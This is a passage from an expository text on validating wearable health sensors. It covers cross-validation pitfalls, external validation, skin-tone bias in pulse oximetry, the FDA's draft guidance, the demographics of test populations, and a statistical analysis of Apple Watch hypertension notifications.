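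Removing difficult readings can improve a score even when there is no leakage. Mehta and colleagues trained and tested one network on three ranges of systolic pressure. The standard deviation of its errors was 15.8 mmHg for pressures from 65 to 200 mmHg, and 12.4 mmHg after they removed readings outside 75 to 150 mmHg. The narrower range excludes many of the hypertensive patients the device is meant to detect.

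### What a split by person still misses

Small studies usually use cross-validation, in which researchers divide participants into groups, often five, and test a model on each group in turn after training it on the others. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, accepts that data should be split by person but argues that researchers may still count windows as if they were independent people, and try several models and report the best.

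Alve simulated studies of 20 to 80 participants in which the sensor data had no connection with the condition. A sound test should give a significant result about 5% of the time. Treating each window as independent gave significant results 70% to 80% of the time, and adding participants did not help. Resampling whole participants to estimate the uncertainty reduced the rate to between 10% and 17%. This is still too high because the resampling ignores the variation from fitting the models.

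Alve proposes a permutation test:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses among participants, keeping each person's windows together.
2. Repeat the entire analysis, including the division into groups, the tuning and the choice of the best model.
3. Do this many times and count how often the shuffled data score at least as well as the real data.

The false-positive rate was then 2.5% to 10%. When a study picked the best of eight candidate models and put only that model through the shuffling, the rate was 24%, compared with 4% when it repeated the whole search. These rates are approximate because each comes from only a few dozen simulated studies.

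On real data, the method showed a difference between two studies that might otherwise have looked similar. In one, identifying depression from the wrist-motion data of 55 people gave an AUROC of 0.93, and none of the 201 analyses of shuffled data did as well. In the other, phone data from 38 students, seven of them with depression, gave 0.64, which analyses of shuffled data often matched. Changing only how the students were assigned to groups moved this result between about 0.62 and 0.82, so a researcher could have published either figure in good faith.

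The permutation test cannot correct for choices that researchers made after looking at earlier results. Alve says that only registering the analysis in advance or testing on a separate group of people can do that.

### Locked models and honest margins of error

Before a final test, the developer should lock the model by fixing its parameters, the preprocessing, the rules for rejecting poor signals and the alert threshold. The test data should be sequestered so that the developers cannot see them. Ideally, someone else should hold the data and run the test once.

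Using a test set repeatedly to compare models causes leakage even if no test record enters training. Suppose a developer tests 20 unrelated models, each with a true AUROC of 0.5, on the same 50 people, 20 of whom have the condition. The best model will typically score about 0.66 by luck. *ExpertoRhythm* avoids this by choosing its settings on 75% of the data and testing only once on the remaining 25%.

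The margin of error also has to reflect the number of people. In the example above, the split by person left 1,000 test windows from 10 people. Each person's windows mostly repeat the same error, so the 1,000 windows carry about as much information as 11 independent readings. The 95% margin of error on the mean error is therefore about 11 mmHg either way, compared with about 1 mmHg if the windows were independent.

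One way to calculate such a margin is to draw participants at random, with repeats allowed, keep all of each person's windows, recalculate the result, and repeat the process several thousand times. This works better for a locked model than in Alve's simulation, because a locked model is not fitted to the test participants. With only 10 people, any method gives a rough answer. Recording another 100 windows from each person would hardly narrow the margin, while recruiting 90 more people would cut it to about 3 mmHg.

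### New hospitals, devices and seasons

Testing on new participants from the same study still involves the same sensors, procedures and type of patient. External validation tests the finished model on data from people, sites or devices not used to build it.

*Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation* (Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff, 2025) describes a network trained on data from surgical patients in VitalDB, a Korean hospital database, and tested on four other datasets. The naive errors for those four datasets come from González and colleagues.

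| Test data | Model's average systolic error (mmHg) | Naive error (mmHg) | Model as share of naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| New VitalDB patients | 12.7 | 14.9 | 85% |
| BCG: 40 mostly healthy people | 10.1 | 12.3 | 82% |
| Sensors: intensive care | 18.5 | 17.6 | 105% |
| PPGBP: people with cardiovascular disease | 18.7 | 16.4 | 114% |
| UCI: intensive care | 25.1 | 17.6 | 142% |

The model kept its modest advantage over the naive guess on the BCG data but did worse than a constant prediction on the other three datasets. A developer who had tested only on BCG could truthfully have reported successful external validation.

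A second network, trained on intensive-care records from the MIMIC database, had an average error of 15.5 mmHg on new MIMIC patients but 36 mmHg on Sensors and 41 mmHg on UCI, even though both collections also come from the MIMIC family of databases. Their average pressures differ from the training data by only about 10 mmHg, which is too little to explain such large errors. A more likely cause is that the teams filtered and scaled the signals differently. A manufacturer could introduce the same kind of difference with a software update.

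Hospital models usually lose less performance in external tests. *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission*, published in January 2026, reports that its best model's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.82 in an external test. The AUROC of the hand-calculated NEWS fell from 0.71 to 0.67 on the same patients. NEWS had not been fitted to the first group, so its fall suggests that the new patients were harder to rank by risk. Most of the model's loss may therefore come from the change in patients rather than from overfitting. Including a fixed score such as NEWS is an easy way to distinguish between these causes.

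Models with fewer inputs may perform better at new hospitals. *Development and validation of a transformer model-based early warning score* tested two versions of an emergency-department model on records from an American hospital. The version that used only vital signs had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.91 for four outcomes and outperformed MEWS on all four. The full version, which used more inputs, had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.87 and was no better than MEWS for septic shock. After retraining on 1% of the new hospital's records, the full version outperformed the simpler one on three of the four outcomes. Extra information can help, as it appeared to with eCART, but a model may first have to learn how each hospital records it.

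Local retraining is a reasonable remedy, but it creates a new model, which needs its own test on records not used in the retraining. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* lists one sepsis model whose AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 at a new site, and another that reached about 0.82 after retraining. The 0.82 figure does not show how well the second model would perform at a hospital that installed it without retraining.

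Many developers never run an external test. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found that only 27 of 75 studies reported external validation and three had prospective evidence.

For wearables, a new device model can matter as much as a new hospital. A different light color, sensor position or sampling rate changes the PPG wave, and new firmware can change the filtering on the same hardware. Potail and colleagues add that compressing a machine-learning model to fit on a watch also changes it, so the test should use the compressed version at the watch's sampling rate. Season matters too, because cold narrows the blood vessels in the skin and weakens the optical signal, and blood pressure tends to be higher in winter.

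A study can test for these effects by holding back one device model, one firmware version or one season from training. It also has to mix these conditions within each hospital. If one hospital uses the old watch in winter and another uses the new watch in summer, a drop in accuracy could come from the hospital, the watch or the season. Using both watches at each hospital in both seasons would separate the three effects.

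## Who is in the test population

A test at a new hospital can still leave out many of the people who will use a device. If every participant is under 40 and light-skinned, the test provides no evidence of how well the device works for older or darker-skinned users, even if the model was locked and the test set was sequestered.

A device may be less accurate for a group that is missing from its training data. If a group is missing from the test data, testers can't tell whether the device is accurate for that group, and if the test includes only a few of its members, they may mistake a real error for chance. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. For example, a manufacturer that trains a model on a million people of every background but tests it on 30 students still won't know whether it is accurate for most groups.

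### How the body changes an optical signal

Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs and scatters light. It absorbs short wavelengths most, so it weakens the green light many watches use to measure heart rate more than it weakens infrared. Body fat changes the path of the light and the depth of the vessels. Older people's stiffer arteries change the shape of the pulse wave. When the heart rhythm is irregular, an early beat may pump too little blood for a wrist sensor to detect. Pregnancy raises the heart rate and blood volume and relaxes the blood vessels, so an algorithm trained on data from adults who are not pregnant may misread the pulse wave.

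Poor circulation weakens the pulse signal. Engineers describe the signal's size by percent modulation, the share of the detected light that varies with each heartbeat. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance, gives 0.3% as an example of a weak signal. Noise equal to 0.03% of the detected light would be a tenth of the signal at 0.3% modulation, compared with a hundredth at 3%.

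Noise scatters the readings or makes the device discard them, so a group with weak signals may have more gaps in its data rather than more visible errors. Bias is harder to deal with because it shifts a group's readings in one direction, and taking more readings does not remove it.

### How a pulse oximeter estimates oxygen

The pulse oximeter is the best-documented example of such a bias. It estimates oxygen saturation, the share of hemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen, which is usually 95% or more in healthy people at sea level. The common design clips onto a finger and shines red light (about 660 nanometers) and infrared light (about 940 nanometers) through it. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more of the red light than hemoglobin with oxygen does. It absorbs less of the infrared light, though the difference is smaller.

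1. For each color, the device separates the part of the signal that pulses with the heart, which comes mainly from arterial blood, from the steady part, which comes mainly from other tissue.
2. It calculates R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared).
3. It converts R to a saturation with a calibration curve.

A textbook approximation of a pulse oximeter's calibration curve is saturation = 110 − 25 × R, where R is the ratio of pulsatile red to infrared light absorption. An R of 0.6 gives 95% and an R of 1 gives 85%. Manufacturers obtain the real curve by having volunteers breathe air with less oxygen and comparing R with the saturation measured in their blood samples. The FDA recommends keeping these volunteers out of the accuracy test because their data were used to train the oximeter, and testing on the same people can overstate its accuracy for new users. Developers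 of machine-learning models should split their data by person for the same reason.

Skin color affects the reading because a red LED emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin blocks the shorter ones more. The light that gets through has a slightly longer average wavelength, which oxygen-poor blood absorbs less, so R comes out too low and the saturation too high. If melanin instead blocked half of the light at every wavelength, R would stay the same, because melanin does not pulse and would halve the pulsing and steady parts alike. If the true R is 0.88 and the device measures 0.76, it displays 91% instead of 88%.

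Other proposed explanations are weak signals and calibration curves based mostly on light-skinned volunteers. Michael Lipnick, Odinakachukwu Ehie and colleagues write in a JAMA commentary, reproduced in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, that researchers have not agreed on how skin interacts with oximeters or why pigment appears to affect only some oximeter models.

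### The clinical evidence

Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago. Later laboratory studies, including one from 2005 that the FDA cites, found that the difference between light and dark skin was largest at low saturations.

In December 2020, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* from Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan drew wide attention to differences in oximeter accuracy between Black and white patients. They compared hospital oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, oxygen saturation in the blood sample was below 88% in 11.7% of the comparisons for Black patients and 3.6% of those for white patients. During the COVID-19 pandemic, such a reading could determine whether a patient received oxygen or a hospital bed. The hospital records gave race rather than skin color,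 and many of the patients were very ill, so it is unclear from these data how much of the gap came from pigment.

The FDA warned about oximeter accuracy in February 2021. In November 2022, its expert panel concluded that prescription oximeters perform differently in patients with dark skin and that this puts these patients at greater risk. The panel also said that other factors, including low blood flow, explain part of the difference.

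Errors in oxygen readings can affect other diagnoses. Under one common rule for scoring sleep studies, a partial drop in airflow counts as a breathing event only if blood oxygen also falls by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Mass General Brigham in Boston, in which oxygen-based scoring caught roughly 20% fewer airflow-defined events in Black participants than in white ones. If someone had 18 events an hour, missing a fifth of them would lower the count to about 14, just below the usual cut-off of 15 for moderate sleep apnea. Oximeter error is a plausible cause, but people also differ in how far their oxygen falls during the same pause in breathing, and a comparison with airflow cannot separate these two explanations.

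The result points to a risk for wearables that detect sleep apnea. If the labels come from oxygen-based scoring, a model can learn to miss the events that the scoring misses, and a test against those labels will count the misses as correct.

### An average that hides a biased group

Manufacturers report an oximeter's accuracy as Arms, the accuracy root mean square. To calculate it, they square the difference between each oximeter reading and the value from the matching blood sample, average the squares and take the square root. Arms combines bias and scatter, since Arms² = (mean error)² + (standard deviation)². If the errors are normally distributed with no bias, an Arms of 3% means about a third of readings are off by more than 3 percentage points.

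Suppose a quarter of an oximeter's test readings come from people with dark skin. The oximeter reads 3 points too high on average for this group and is unbiased for everyone else. The standard deviation of the error is 2 points in both groups.

| Group | Share of readings | Mean error (points) | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and medium skin | 75% | 0 | 2.0% |
| Dark skin | 25% | 3 | 3.6% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.75 | 2.5% |

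The overall Arms is below the FDA's limit of 3%, but the device would fail if it were tested only on the dark-skinned group. If that group supplied only 15% of the readings, the overall Arms would fall to 2.3% without the device becoming any more accurate.

Overall figures also appear in marketing. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an Arms of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones". This is a good overall result, but buyers need the mean error for each group because the overall figure does not rule out a difference between groups. An oximeter with no bias in three-quarters of readings, a bias of 2 points in the rest and a standard deviation of 1.25 points within each set would also have an Arms of 1.6%.

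### The FDA's draft guidance for oximeters

The FDA's 2013 guidance recommends testing an oximeter on at least ten healthy adults. At least two of them, or 15% if that is more, should have "darkly pigmented" skin, but the tester has to judge who qualifies.

The January 2025 draft raises the minimum to 150 healthy adults. Investigators lower each person's oxygen level in a laboratory and collect at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter and blood readings, spread across saturations from 70% to 100%. They should account for everyone who enrolled and for every incomplete pair, which makes it harder to leave out people for whom the device works badly.

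The FDA recommends assessing skin color in two ways. Investigators first match each participant's forehead to the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten colors from light (1) to dark (10). At least 25% of participants should fall in each of three bands: 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. Investigators also measure color with an instrument and calculate the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

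L* is lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, and b* is yellowness. With a b* of 15, skin with a lightness of 70 has an ITA of 53°, and skin with a lightness of 30 has an ITA of −53°. At least half of the participants in the darkest band should have an ITA of −50° or lower.

The oximeter should then meet three criteria:

- The overall Arms is below 3%.
- The largest difference in mean error between any two Monk bands is below 3.5 points at saturations from 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points at higher saturations.
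- The difference in mean error across 100° of ITA, measured where the sensor touches the skin, is below the same limits.

Under the draft, the whole 95% confidence interval for each criterion should satisfy the limit. This gives manufacturers a reason to run larger studies, because a small study gives a wide interval that is more likely to cross the limit. If they only had to avoid finding a significant difference, a small study would help them pass.

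The oximeter in the table would fail the second criterion at saturations above 85%, where its difference of 3 points is twice the limit. At lower saturations, it could pass only if the margin of error were under half a point.

The FDA had not finalized the draft guidance by early December 2026, so it has not yet replaced the 2013 guidance. The Federal Register (2025) notice invited comments until March 10, 2025, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* again included pulse oximeters. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing the guidance is among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027. For oximeters already on sale, MedTech Dive reports that the FDA recommended that makers evaluate them for differences by skin tone and submit the data. The agency also plans to list online the models labeled as performing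 without such differences.

### Criticism of the draft

Lipnick and colleagues consider the draft a significant improvement but object to its uniform sample size. They expect that only one or two manufacturers could soon run 150-person studies, because these are expensive and few laboratories can do them. Prices could rise and cheaper models could disappear, which would also harm patients. They prefer an adaptive design, in which a study can stop early if the device is clearly accurate. The FDA mentions this option but sets no minimum size for it.

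They also point out that a study could meet the quotas with only 12.5% of participants (about 19 in a study of 150) having objectively dark skin, because half of a 25% band may have an ITA above −50°. Setting ITA cut-offs for all three bands would fix this with little extra work, since investigators already have to measure ITA.

Manufacturers often warm participants' hands before the test, which improves blood flow and strengthens the signal. Some data suggest that warming can mask differences in performance between skin colors. The FDA would have manufacturers disclose the range of percent modulation but would not ban warming. An oximeter could therefore meet every criterion on 150 people with warm hands and still give biased readings for a cold patient with low blood pressure. Testing more people with warm hands would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of performance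 under the wrong conditions.

Lipnick and colleagues also question the limits on bias, which rest largely on preliminary data from one or two oximeters. The draft covers only medical oximeters, while many home users buy cheap ones that the FDA has never cleared.

### Who takes part in studies of consumer wearables

Tests of consumer devices are usually much smaller. *The Representation of Different Populations* (Schipper, Oumar Djibrillah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 186 studies of consumer wearables that compared PPG readings with a reference. The median study had 30 participants. Most studies measured pulse rate, 25 measured oxygen saturation and only seven measured blood pressure.

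Only 35 studies (19%) reported skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it burns and tans. The reviewers could estimate the share of each type in 19 studies with 876 participants. The median share was 33% for type II and 0% for both type V (brown skin) and type VI (dark brown or black skin). Reporting rose from 4% of studies in 2019 to 38% in 2025, but the share of darker-skinned participants showed no clear trend.

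These figures describe who took part and do not measure how accurate the devices were. Some studies may have included people with dark skin even though the median was 0%, and most studies did not report skin tone. The review shows that the published evidence could rarely reveal a difference in accuracy by skin tone if one existed.

The median study had no participants over 65 and none with obesity. Across all the studies with usable data, however, 20% of participants were older adults and 14% had obesity, because a few large studies of patients included many people from both groups. An estimated 97% of the older adults were in studies of patients, so healthy older people, a large market for watches, were almost absent.

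Some of these gaps were deliberate. Thirty-one studies admitted only younger adults, probably because many of the tests involved hard exercise, and 81 excluded people with cardiovascular disease. No study excluded anyone for skin tone, but Schipper and colleagues suspect that recruitment methods and other barriers kept darker-skinned people out. Twenty-six of the studies recruited only from a university or research group.

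### What 85 participants can reveal

Even a study that meets a quota may be too small to detect a difference. The minimum quotas in the FDA's draft for cuffless blood pressure devices allow a skin-tone band to hold only about 21 of the 85 participants. If each of those 21 contributes one error and the standard deviation is 8 mmHg, the limit in Criterion 1, then the standard error of the band's mean error is 8 / √21 = 1.75 mmHg. For a sample of 21, the 95% margin of error is 2.09 times that, or about ±3.6 mmHg.

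If the device really reads 3 mmHg too low in this band, a typical study would estimate a bias of −3 with an interval from −6.6 to 0.6. The interval includes zero, so the researchers would report no significant bias.

| People in the band | Total participants, if the band is a quarter | Margin of error (mmHg) | Chance of detecting a bias of 3 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 85 | ±3.6 | 37% |
| 50 | 200 | ±2.3 | 74% |
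| 110 | 440 | ±1.5 | 97% |

Taking several readings from each person reduces the margin of error only a little. If the standard deviation of the personal averages is 6.95 mmHg, the most that Criterion 2 allows, the margin for 21 people is still 3.2 mmHg. The margin on the difference between the band and the other 64 participants is larger, about 4 mmHg, because both averages are uncertain.

A study of 85 people can still detect a large bias. An error of 8 mmHg in one band, for example, would almost certainly produce a significant result. But finding "no significant difference" does not prove that the device works equally well for everyone. The FDA acknowledges that showing this may take a larger sample, but the blood pressure draft does not specify a size.

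### People who already own a device

Large studies often recruit people who already own a watch, an inexpensive method that can bring in hundreds of thousands of participants. But owners tend to be younger, healthier and wealthier than the people at highest risk. In the Apple Heart Study, only about 6% of participants were 65 or older, although atrial fibrillation mainly affects older people. A sample this large gives very precise estimates for people like those who enrolled, but its size doesn't make it representative of everyone else.

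The same selection affects training data when a company builds a model from its customers' records. This matters less if the product is only for similar customers. If a health service plans to give watches to older patients, the testers should lend devices to people who would not have bought one.

### Children monitored with adult models

Children differ from adults in ways that affect both the sensor and the model. Zheng, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Wearable Devices in Pediatric Clinical Care*, list smaller wrists, faster heart and breathing rates, more movement and developmental changes. A heart rate of 130 beats per minute is normal for a baby but alarming in a resting adult, so an alert set from adult data would go off constantly in babies. A filter that rejects fast pulses as noise could also remove a crying baby's true heart rate.

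The evidence for children is limited. Zheng and colleagues found 36 clinical studies of pediatric wearables published between 2014 and 2025, mostly small, single-hospital pilots. Few measured outcomes such as readmission or death. Among the wrist and arm bands, motion sensors appeared 12 times and PPG only twice, so little of this research applies to optical monitoring. The reviewers also note a lack of pediatric labeling and approval for consumer and AI-driven devices.

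Researchers cannot ethically lower a healthy child's oxygen saturation to 70% to check an oximeter. For devices intended for children under 12, the FDA therefore suggests testing the pediatric sensor on adults with a range of skin tones and adding blood samples from children in the intended age group. Those samples may not cover the full range of saturations, and illness or a delay between the blood sample and the oximeter reading can add error. This compromise is reasonable for a sensor but gives weaker support for a machine-learning model, because adults' heart rates and arteries differ from children's.

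### Demographics in public FDA summaries

Buyers often cannot find out who a device was tested on. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 AI devices authorized between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported participants' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not report their age. Most of the devices were radiology software, so the figures for wearables may differ. The FDA may have seen details that the summaries omit, but a hospital choosing a monitor has only the summaries.

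### Should tests have quotas?

None of the 186 consumer studies excluded anyone for skin tone, but without quotas, the typical study that reported skin tone had almost no participants with dark skin. This is the best argument for quotas. A quota forces the manufacturer to recruit from more places, and even 21 people can reveal a serious fault before the product goes on sale.

Cost is a real objection, especially for small companies, and each characteristic with its own recruitment quota makes a study more expensive. Three skin-tone bands, three age groups and two sexes make 18 combinations, so a study of 85 people would average fewer than five in each. Yet the effects of such characteristics may add up in one person, and Schipper and colleagues give the example of an older user with obesity and dark skin. No affordable study can recruit enough people for every combination, but a manufacturer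 could recruit extra people from the few combinations most likely to cause problems, given how its sensor works.

The categories are also crude. Race is a poor substitute for skin color, raters may judge the same forehead differently, and a forehead can be darker than the fingertip under the sensor. Even a well-measured band groups people with quite different skin colors. Analyzing the error against ITA as a continuous scale avoids the cut-offs and uses data from every participant, so it can often detect a trend that a comparison of small bands would miss. This analysis still needs people at both ends of the scale, which a quota provides.

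Equal quotas help compare groups, but they do not reproduce the population that will use the device. The oximeter with a 3-point bias in dark skin will have an average error of 0.3 points if 10% of its users have dark skin, and 2.7 points if 90% do. Publishing the error and its margin for each group would let a hospital calculate the average error for its own patients.

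## From accuracy to the meaning of an alert: hypertension notifications

Apple's hypertension notification feature, which the FDA cleared in September 2025, tells some watch wearers that they may have hypertension but never displays a blood pressure reading. Apple's published results are detailed enough to work out how much a wearer can conclude from an alert, or from a month without one.

FDA (2025) cleared the feature for sale without a prescription, based on a comparison with hospital software that looks for a heart-muscle disease in ECGs. The feature is intended for people aged 22 or older who are not pregnant and have not been diagnosed with hypertension. It is not cleared for diagnosing hypertension or checking whether treatment is working.

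### From pulse waves to a notification

Apple (2025) describes the algorithm in a validation paper. The watch records 60 seconds of PPG about every two hours and uses its accelerometer to keep only segments in which the wearer is sitting still. The software then works in three steps:

1. A deep-learning model turns each segment into a set of numbers that describe the pulse wave. Apple trained this model by self-supervised learning, in which a model learns the structure of signals without labels, as LSM-2 did. The data came from more than 86,000 people and included no blood pressure readings.
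2. Linear models convert those numbers into a risk score. Apple developed them with watch data and home cuff readings from more than 9,800 people.
3. The software discards scores from sleep, averages the others over 30 days and sends a notification if the average passes a threshold.

Someone who wears the watch for 12 waking hours a day supplies about 180 segments a month. If the errors in those segments were independent, averaging them would shrink the random error by a factor of about 13. Averaging would not remove a bias, such as one caused by unusually stiff arteries, and the same bias would probably be present the next month.

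Apple avoided several faults common in this field. It kept each person's data in only one development set and locked the model before the final check. The labels came from cuff measurements, so they were independent of the model's inputs. Apple set the threshold to keep false alerts rare, which meant missing more cases.

The published results are for the September 2025 version. Apple may make certain changes under a plan the FDA authorized in advance. In August, Christoffel (2026) reported in *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better* that the agency was reviewing an upgrade. New hardware can also need its own clearance. Apple warned that, for this reason, the feature might be missing from the Series 12 and Ultra 4 in some regions at launch, according to MacRumors' *Upgrading to Apple Watch Series 12 Could Cost You Hypertension Notifications* (2026).

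### The validation study

Apple enrolled 2,229 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. One cohort had no known risk factors, and Apple selected the other based on past blood pressure values and other risk factors. Apple asked participants to wear the watch for at least 12 hours a day for 30 days and to measure their blood pressure twice a day with an Omron upper-arm cuff. It counted a person as hypertensive if the home readings averaged at least 130 mmHg systolic or 80 mmHg diastolic.

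The main analysis covered the 1,863 people with at least 15 days of usable data. Of these, 585 had hypertension.

| Category, from home cuff readings | Participants | Notified | Share notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (below 120 and below 80) | 970 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Elevated (120–129 and below 80) | 308 | 53 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension (130–134 or 80–84) | 304 | 90 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension (135 or more, or 85 or more) | 281 | 151 | 53.7% |

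The watch notified 241 of the 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2% (95% confidence interval 37.2% to 45.3%). It sent no notification to 1,179 of the 1,278 without it, a specificity of 92.3%. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) gives 214 instead of 241, evidently a misprint, because it also reports 41.2% and 214 of 585 would be 36.6%.

The share of people notified rises with each blood pressure category, which is good evidence that the risk score follows blood pressure across a group. Overall sensitivity therefore depends on how severe the cases are. Nearly half of the hypertensive participants (48%) were in stage 2. If only a quarter of watch owners with undiagnosed hypertension were in stage 2, the feature would detect about 36% of all undiagnosed cases in that group.

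Of the 99 false alerts, 53 went to people with elevated blood pressure. Apple argues that these people may also benefit from talking to their doctor. That is reasonable, since someone who averages 129 mmHg is at nearly the same risk as someone who averages 131. But European guidelines generally set a higher home threshold for hypertension, 135/85, which is the line between stage 1 and stage 2 in Apple's study. By that definition, only 151 of the 340 alerts (44%) were correct.

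### Differences by age, weight and ethnicity

Apple compared groups using the ratio of their sensitivities and the ratio of their specificities. A ratio of 1 means equal performance. The calculation adjusts for blood pressure, age, sex, race and body mass index (BMI), so a lower ratio does not simply mean that one group had milder cases.

| Groups compared | Ratio of sensitivities (95% interval) | Ratio of specificities (95% interval) |
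|---|---|---|
| Under 60 / 60 and over | 0.69 (0.55–0.85) | 1.09 (1.04–1.15) |
| BMI up to 30 / above 30 | 0.67 (0.55–0.81) | 1.06 (1.02–1.11) |
| Hispanic / not Hispanic | 1.41 (1.07–1.88) | 1.02 (0.97–1.06) |
| Not Asian / Asian | 1.42 (0.86–2.35) | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Lighter skin (types I–IV) / darker skin (V–VI) | 1.11 (0.84–1.47) | 0.98 (0.93–1.02) |

People under 60 with hypertension were 31% less likely to get an alert than comparable older people, and people with a BMI of 30 or less were 33% less likely than heavier people. Both groups also had fewer false alerts. Apple suggests that older and heavier users may have more advanced disease or blood vessels at higher risk.

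Another possible explanation is that the model relies partly on signs of age and weight, as some models that estimate pressure in mmHg do. It would then flag more older and heavier people whether or not their pressure was high, which would produce the higher sensitivity and lower specificity shown in the table. Apple could measure this effect by testing a simple rule based on age and BMI in the same participants. If the rule did nearly as well as the watch, the optical signal would add little to what the wearer already knows.

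The ratio for Hispanic participants suggests better detection, with no clear loss of specificity. Apple's discussion does not mention this result. It may be due to chance, because the analysis compared eight characteristics and the ratio's interval comes close to 1.

The data are too limited to support Apple's conclusion that, after adjustment, performance for Asian participants was on par with everyone else's. The best estimate is that sensitivity was 42% higher in non-Asian participants, with an interval from 14% lower to more than double. The difference is not statistically significant but could still be large, as with a skin-tone band of 21 people in a blood pressure test.

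### What an alert means at different prevalences

The PPV of an alert follows from three numbers:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In Apple's study, 31.4% of the people analyzed had hypertension. The watch sent 340 alerts, of which 241 were correct, so the PPV was 71%. Now suppose 1,000 younger people wear the watch and 10% of them have undiagnosed hypertension.

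| | Hypertension | No hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified | 41 | 70 | 111 |
| Not notified | 59 | 830 | 889 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The PPV falls to 37%, so nearly two in three alerts are false.

The 71% PPV is easily misapplied to groups in which undiagnosed hypertension is less common. Live in the Future's *The Apple Watch Catches 41% of Undiagnosed Hypertension* roughly estimates 3.4 million correct alerts and 3.3 million false ones among 60 million eligible wearers worldwide. It gives the PPV as 71%, but those counts imply 51%. Undiagnosed hypertension affects about 17% of the people in this estimate who could properly use the feature, roughly half the share in Apple's study.

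### Estimates for the US population

In February 2026, Jordana Cohen, Adam Bress and colleagues published a research letter in *JAMA* that applied Apple's results to American adults. According to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*, they used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a government survey that measures people's health directly. They selected 3,983 people from 2017–2020 who fitted the feature's intended use, representing 127 million adults. In that population, the PPV would be 69.1%, and 79% of people who received no alert would not have hypertension.

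Prevalence varies greatly by group, and so does the meaning of an alert. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood* gives these probabilities of hypertension:

| Group | Before any result | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
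| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

Each row is calculated from the same two likelihood ratios. An alert is 5.35 times as common in people with hypertension as in people without it (41.2% against 7.7%), and getting no alert is 0.64 times as common (58.8% against 92.3%). For someone over 60, the odds of hypertension before any result are 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. After an alert, the odds are 0.82 × 5.35 = 4.4, a probability of 81%. With no alert, they are 0.82 × 0.64 = 0.52, a probability of 34%.

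epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) describes these ratios as moderate evidence for hypertension and weak evidence against it. The evidence against is weak because most people get no alert whether they have hypertension or not. A test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a negative likelihood ratio of about 0.1, and a negative result would lower the risk of a person over 60 from 45% to 8%.

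A month without an alert raises the probability that a person does not have hypertension by only about nine percentage points, from about 70% in the whole group to 79%. If all 127 million adults wore the watch, the estimates imply that about 15 million would receive a correct alert, 7 million would receive a false one, and 22 million would have hypertension but receive no alert.

The estimates by age are probably somewhat too far apart, because the calculation uses the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone, while Apple found that both differ by age. Apple's ratios roughly fit a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 86% in people aged 60 and over, and 36% and 94% in younger people. With those values, the chance of hypertension after an alert would be 76% instead of 81% in the older group, and 49% instead of 47% in people under 30. The estimates after no alert would hardly change.

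Another weakness, harder to correct, is that NHANES measures blood pressure during a single examination while Apple averaged a month of home readings, and the two methods do not classify exactly the same people as hypertensive. These weaknesses do not make the absence of an alert a reliable sign of health, since a 65-year-old who receives no alert still has about a one-in-three chance of hypertension.

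### The 366 people left out

Apple's main analysis excluded 366 of the 2,229 participants, or 16%, because they had too little watch or cuff data or had broken the study's rules in a major way. The exclusions were not spread evenly. People with the two darkest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale made up 15.1% of those enrolled and 12.2% of those analyzed. Converting Apple's percentages to people gives these approximate counts:

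| Group | Enrolled | Analyzed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest skin types (V and VI) | 337 | 227 | 33% |
| Other skin types | 1,892 | 1,636 | 14% |
| Everyone | 2,229 | 1,863 | 16% |

The analysis therefore lost a third of the participants with the darkest skin and about 30% of Black participants, two groups that overlap heavily.

Apple does not give the reasons for exclusion by group. The watch may have collected too few clean segments from participants with dark skin, because melanin weakens the optical signal. In that case, the feature would also work for fewer customers with dark skin. Or these participants may have taken fewer cuff readings, perhaps because of their working hours or the support they received from the study team. That would be a fault in the study but not in the watch. A table of exclusion reasons by skin type would distinguish between these explanations.

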